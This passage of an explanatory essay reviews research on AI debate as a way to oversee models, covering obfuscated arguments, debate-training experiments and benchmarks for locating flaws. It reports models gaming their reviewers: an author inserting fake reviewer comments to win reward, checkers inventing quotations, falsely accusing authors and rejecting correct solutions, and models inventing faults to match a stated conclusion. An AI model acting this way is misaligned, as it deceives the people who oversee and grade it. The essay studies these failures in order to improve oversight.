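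For the payment program, a formal proof could show that it never sends the bank two charges for the same order if the bank's system behaves in a certain way. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the bank's system behaves that way and whether the formal statement captures what customers mean by paying twice. The reviewer can judge these remaining questions directly if there are only a few, and use debate if there are many.

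The single-author protocols already divide the work this way, with a mathematical proof that the conclusion follows from the answers and random checks of the answers themselves. For the 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked their theorem about varying human answers in Lean, and they advise readers to trust the formal version's constants over those in the paper. The Lean proof shows that the protocol works for a given K, but not whether a plan for reviewing caffeine studies has a small K, or whether people judge those studies well.

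Formal proof helps only when the author can find a proof, and an expert's well-founded hunch usually comes without one. A strategic author can also hide flaws in the formal statement or its assumptions. Someone has to read both, because a proof of the wrong statement is still valid. If they run to thousands of lines, the reviewer must again choose which parts to open based on what looks doubtful.

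### What each proposal asks for

| Proposal | Who chooses what the reviewer opens | What has to exist in full | Which arguments pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out every step | The checker | The whole argument, in steps a person can judge | Any argument short enough to write out; only sturdy ones if people's answers vary |
| Planted questions | The checker, who also makes up test questions | Only the parts that someone opens | Those with subquestions the checker can imitate; no general guarantee yet |
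| Re-encoding | Chance | The whole argument, in encoded form | Mathematical arguments, including fragile ones |
| Fixed record and random checks | Chance | The author's complete record of questions and answers | Robust arguments that follow a known procedure |
| Rewinding | Chance | The same record, inside the AI's saved state | Robust arguments that follow a known procedure |
| Signed answers | Nobody, since the signatures cover every answer | A signed answer to every question | Any argument, including fragile ones, if the signer is honest |
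| Formal proof | Nobody, since a computer reads every step | The formal proof and its assumptions | Claims that someone can state and prove formally |

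## What have experiments with language models shown?

Researchers have learned a fair amount about debate from experiments with language models, but very little about obfuscated arguments. Most of the experiments compare how well a weaker reviewer judges with and without a debate. They rarely include an author who hides a single flaw among many sound steps, so a reviewer who does well in them may still do badly against such an author.

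### One trained prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou ran what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained models. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a collection of long texts that Michael and colleagues had given to human debaters. Each debate started from the author's claim that one answer was right. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, acted as the reviewer and judged the last claim by majority vote.

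The author and the checker started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Later runs used models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training moved the checker's probabilities closer to the verdicts after every batch of debates, and adjusted the author to earn more reward after every fifth batch.

Neither the author nor the checker learned much. The checker's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without improving. The author's average reward stayed mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from its starting point stayed flat. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen author would probably have done about as well. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training and did no better. In a transcript from the middle-sized model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the checker's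 probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the whole passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol has good incentives in theory but that ordinary training doesn't lead models to follow them. They call the failure structural, but the limitations they list, including small models, shallow trees and unreliable verdicts, are a simpler explanation that fits the results at least as well. An author that can't write a relevant subclaim isn't yet playing the game the theorem describes. Their abstract says the models settled on strategies that exploited the checker's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little the author changed during training. The rules also departed from the theory by letting the checker give a separate probability for each subclaim. In the payment example, separate estimates let a lying author profit.

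Guan and Hou's experiment did not test obfuscation. They planted no hidden flaws, did not measure obfuscation, and used shallow trees, which lack the long chains of claims in which it arises. Their plan for future work starts with getting consistent verdicts on single leaves and ends with a test that uses deep trees and hidden flaws.

### Does debate make a better training signal?

The larger training experiments use a simpler game in which nobody expands a claim. The author writes a whole solution, the checker writes a critique, and a weaker model acts as the reviewer, deciding whether the final answer is right. These experiments can show what a checker learns when it is rewarded for objections, but not whether expanding claims finds hidden flaws.

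Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The reviewer was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. In one arm, the trained model acted as the author, and its reward depended only on the reviewer's judgment of its solution. In another, the same model also acted as a checker and wrote a critique for the reviewer to read, and the author and checker had zero-sum rewards.

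Without a checker, the author learned to fool the reviewer. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments written as if they came from the reviewer or the checker in about 90% of cases. The reviewer's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The author's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

With a checker, the reviewer's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, versus 72.6% without a checker. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a checker. Kenton and colleagues value the stability more than the two extra points, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

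They also trained the author, without a checker, to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, so splitting an argument into parts did not help when no checker was challenging them.

In one of their tests, the prompt told the author to give wrong answers, but the rewards soon outweighed this instruction and the author learned to solve the problems correctly. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test. The instruction worked against the reward, whereas a strategic author gives false answers because they get accepted, so training on acceptance would only encourage it.

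Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated one with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes many solutions and the experimenters keep the one the reviewer rates highest. This has some of the effect of training the model to get high ratings from that reviewer. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 50,000 calls and cost about $500 per question. The 28 questions came from coding problems, visual puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean.

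On the coding problems, selecting more strongly for the reviewer's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critique removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the coding problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Picking the most effective critiques made no measurable difference compared with using any critique the model wrote. The group says its samples were too small to detect a modest benefit and that its questions may have been too easy to need a stronger checker.

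### Checkers that attack correct answers

Debate training also taught checkers to mislead the reviewer. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the checker wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. They now think this is the default result of training with debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped it, although a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error.

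The limit didn't make the checker honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It objected to ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real. The checker also invented quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the question when it faced a deliberately weakened reviewer. Letting the author reply made that reviewer's verdicts more reliable, though the reply was written in capital letters and accused the checker.

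Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent July 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, in which reward hacking got worse during debate training. The author and checker were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the problems were easier. The author's solutions improved, but the reviewer increasingly rejected correct ones because the checker had learned to denounce every solution in strong language. In the longer version of the debate, the checker first agreed with the author, then attacked in the last turn, when the author could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues attributed this to the rules, which gave the checker the last word and no reason to be honest. The detailed results came from a single training run of each kind.

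A reviewer may follow a bad checker even if nobody has trained the checker to win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired strong models with weaker reviewers on code and logic problems and let the checker choose whether to agree with the author. It scored reviewers on how well they judged both right and wrong answers. In three of five pairings, debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the author. In those pairings, the checker was better than the reviewer at spotting wrong answers, and the reviewer checked its objections. Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where debate made no difference and the reviewer tended to summarise what the checker had said. Adding rebuttals did not improve the results.

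*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version of the work, tested Qwen3.5-35B as the reviewer with Qwen3.5-122B as the checker. The reviewer's recall (roughly, the share of answers it sorted correctly) was 0.875 when the checker was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of the drop must come from the questions, since those that mislead a strong checker are probably harder. But the researchers suspect that the reviewer was mostly rubber-stamping, although its prompt told it to verify the solution for itself.

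In the comments, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, objected that a checker who is free to agree isn't an opponent, and called the method a "scaffolded grader". He wanted tests in which one side tries to deceive. Elasky and his colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial and said they planned to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial debates.

In drill-down, the reviewer therefore needs protection from the checker as well as from the author. Bluster is less useful to the checker than in a written critique, because the checker has to take its objection down to a leaf that the reviewer can judge directly, but the reviewer can still make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer wrongly faults 1% of true leaves when left alone and 5% when a persuasive checker argues against them. Over twenty passes through a sound plan, the chance of at least one false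 alarm rises from 18% to 64%. The reviewer could penalize the checker for objections that fail, much as one version of the rules for the physics debates penalized debaters for choosing the next claim. Prover-estimator debate leaves less room for bluster, since the checker only states probabilities.

Honest checkers also have trouble convincing reviewers. Kenton and colleagues trained a checker with the correct answers available. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the reviewer. Arcadia Alignment noticed a related problem in a checker that couldn't think privately before writing. It would announce several flaws and withdraw each one before finding a real one, and by then the reviewer had stopped believing it.

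### Can models name the faulty step?

A checker in a drill-down has to say which claim is false, and most debate experiments don't measure this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets to test it, covering medicine; mathematics and science; programming; law and surgery; and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked the errors. For one dataset of 191 graduate-level science questions, they edited wrong solutions so that the mistakes would fool a non-expert with internet access, and recorded the first wrong step.

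| Model | Flawed solutions it called flawed | Flawed solutions where it named the right error | Sound solutions it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 58% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 54% |

All five models, from 2024 and early 2025, noticed that something was wrong far more often than they could identify the error. The ones that caught nearly every flawed solution also rejected many sound ones. In another dataset, models had to find faulty reasoning in arguments that reached the right verdict about code. The best model named the error 24% of the time, compared with 26% for human programmers.

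Newer tests use longer tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in real AI agent runs of 20 to 200 steps. People had marked the mistakes by hand. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on terminal tasks, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed at all.

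The flaws could still be found, however. The researchers then trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on the marked mistakes, and it found flaws more often than any of the six. It also worked on unseen scientific tasks. The training helped because the agents had made ordinary mistakes, which a checker can learn to spot with practice. No known training would help a checker choose between two ranges that might contain a factor of RSA-2048.

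Stronger models do better on research papers but still miss things. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test on 200 mathematics papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, but it found every issue in only 92 papers. Eleven models together missed 72 issues. By contrast, in *MedPhysBench* (2026), which planted errors in medical physics calculations, GPT-6 Astra caught at least 95% of the errors in every size group. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted seven errors in copies of a project, one in each. Only one error, a script that generated random numbers and passed them off as government earthquake data, changed the AI graders' marks much. A test script that tested nothing made little difference. The experiment compared marks, so the graders may have noticed some of the other errors and thought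 them minor.

A checker that is wrongly told that a conclusion is false may invent a fault to match. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight models 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions and asked for the first false step. Telling the models the right answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged as flawed by 30 percentage points. In 50 other cases the solution was sound, but the researchers told seven of the models that a different, wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of these sound solutions that the models called flawed rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new accusations they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. When the researchers instead told models that a solution's own wrong answer was correct, the rate of reported errors fell by 66 points.

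A checker facing an obfuscated argument is in a similar position, since it knows that the conclusion is false and has to blame something. The checkers in those 50 cases had false information about the conclusion, but a checker with true information would usually be wrong too if it guessed at a step, because nearly all the steps are sound.

Human experts also disagree about where errors occur. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Part of any model's low score for locating errors therefore reflects disagreement among annotators about where an error begins.

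Datasets of marked errors contain mostly errors that people can locate, because somebody had to find or insert each one, and better models won't change this. Annotators would think an obfuscated argument in a real pull request was sound and label it correct.

### An experiment that could detect obfuscation

Irving thinks relying on studies too underpowered to detect obfuscation has also held back detailed empirical work on it. In a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen, he said his team hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments. Barnes calls for very high reliability partly because an experiment designed to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

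The 2023 human study found 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for questioning a single adviser. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 250 debates in each condition to detect a difference of that size. But two or three failures in twenty long debates are enough to cast serious doubt on a method that is supposed to be right almost always.

A more decisive experiment would use deep trees in which the researchers know where the flaw is but neither the author nor the checker can work it out. It could follow the factoring example used by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The researchers would multiply two large primes, keep the primes secret, and let the author argue that the product has no factor in any range. At every split, the researchers would know which claim is false. The weakness of this test is that models and reviewers would recognise a factoring problem and could learn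 to distrust any argument of that form.

A more ordinary-looking programming version could use a payment program that charges a customer twice when the cryptographic hash of the order number matches a value stored in the code. The researchers pick a forty-digit order number and store its hash, so they know which order triggers the fault. The author claims that no order is charged twice and divides the claim by ranges of order numbers. The checker can see that the code looks wrong but can't tell which range is affected. If the rules let the checker require a division by parts of the program, it finds the faulty line at once. The same program could therefore test whether drill-down fails under the author's division and whether changing the rules fixes the problem.

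The test set would also need sound programs and programs with ordinary, locatable bugs, all of about the same length. Without sound programs, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The researchers could record how often the checker picks the false branch at each split. With four branches, this would be about 25% if the flaw is unlocatable. They could also compare an author that only makes mistakes with one that is trained to get its programs accepted and can choose how to divide them. None of the published experiments makes that comparison, though it bears most directly on whether drill-down stops authors who plan around it.

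Testing for high reliability is also feasible. If a reviewer made no mistakes in 59 debates, researchers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%. With no mistakes in 299 debates, they could be equally confident that it was below 1%. At an hour per debate, the longer test would take a reviewer about 300 hours. By comparison, *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking for recent mathematics problems, took more than 500 hours of human labor to annotate.
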